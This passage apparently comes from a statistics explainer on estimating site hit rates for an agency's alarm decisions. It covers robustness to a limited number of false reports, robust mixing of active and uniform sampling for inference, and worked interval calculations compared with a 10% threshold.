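This guarantee also takes effect slowly. Suppose two sites have hit rates of 10% and 5%, and β = 1/4. Over 10,000 rounds, the budget allows 20 false reports, and the target for the worse site is about 4,100 visits. If an attacker uses all 20 to turn misses at that site into hits, its observed hit rate rises by 1.4 standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 70% of the time. Over a million rounds, the budget is 63 false reports, and the interval contains the true rate about 91% of the time.

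Halder and colleagues ran no simulations with corrupted rewards, so these calculations may be a better guide than the theorem to what happens over realistic horizons. The theorem also does not cover a dishonest inspector who sees the learner's choice first, or a test that gives a constant share of wrong results.

### When the agency misjudges where its model is wrong

An agency may also want to know the average risk across many sites, perhaps to decide on a region-wide warning. If a model predicts the risk at every site, inspectors can concentrate on the sites where its predictions are least reliable. This is called active inference. With n sites, a prediction f for each, an inspection result Y and an inspection probability π, the estimate is the average over all sites of

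f + (Y − f) / π

for inspected sites, and f for the rest. The weighting corrects the model's errors on average, even if the model is poor. But the variance depends on the average of e²/π, where e² is the expected squared error of the prediction. If the agency rarely inspects sites where the model is badly wrong, a few heavily weighted surprises make the estimate very noisy.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reduces this risk by mixing active and uniform sampling. Suppose an agency can inspect 10% of its sites and believes that nearly all the model's errors are in one half of them, so it inspects 19% of that half and 1% of the other. The table shows the part of the variance that depends on the inspection probabilities, as a percentage of its value under uniform sampling. "Halfway" is the geometric mean of the active and uniform probabilities,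 rescaled to fit the budget.

| Sampling | Errors are where the agency expects | Errors are equal in both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 100% |
| Active | 55% | 526% |
| Halfway | 62% | 165% |

The halfway rule keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the damage. Li and colleagues first collect some results to estimate the model's errors, then choose the mixture with the lowest variance under the worst errors within a set distance of those estimates. If the error estimates become accurate as data accumulate, the mixture with the lowest estimated variance is provably no worse in large samples than uniform or active sampling.

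The tests used a US post-election survey, California census data and three sets of texts labelled by a language model. In the survey, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling when there was little data for estimating the errors. Relying on the language model's stated confidence often produced wide intervals, because when the model is overconfident, some texts have only a tiny chance of being checked by a human. The robust method did about as well as the better alternative in nearly every test, and sometimes clearly better. Its performance still depends on how much misjudgment the analyst allows for, and a poor choice can make the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it.

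Unlike a bandit learner, the method does not look for the riskiest site. It can support a warning for a region, but a warning for a single site requires enough inspections at that site.

### Comparing an interval with an alarm threshold

An interval has to allow for sampling error, adaptive collection and possible false reports before an agency compares it with its alarm threshold. Suppose a site has 28 hits in 400 visits, a recorded rate of 7%, and the threshold is 10%. The second row below uses the confidence sequence with ρ = 10 and the estimated standard deviation, so it is approximate. The third row repeats the calculation for every count from 23 to 33 hits, in case up to five reports are false.

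| What the interval allows for | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | 4.5% to 9.5% |
| Sampling error and adaptive collection | 3.0% to 11.0% |
| Sampling error, adaptive collection and five false reports | 2.1% to 12.6% |

The ordinary interval appears to justify an all-clear because it lies entirely below 10%, but the wider intervals do not. If the recorded rate stayed at 7% and no more than five reports were false, the upper limit would fall below 10% after about 1,150 visits. A learner that had found a site with a higher hit rate would probably not make the extra 750 visits unless the agency required them.
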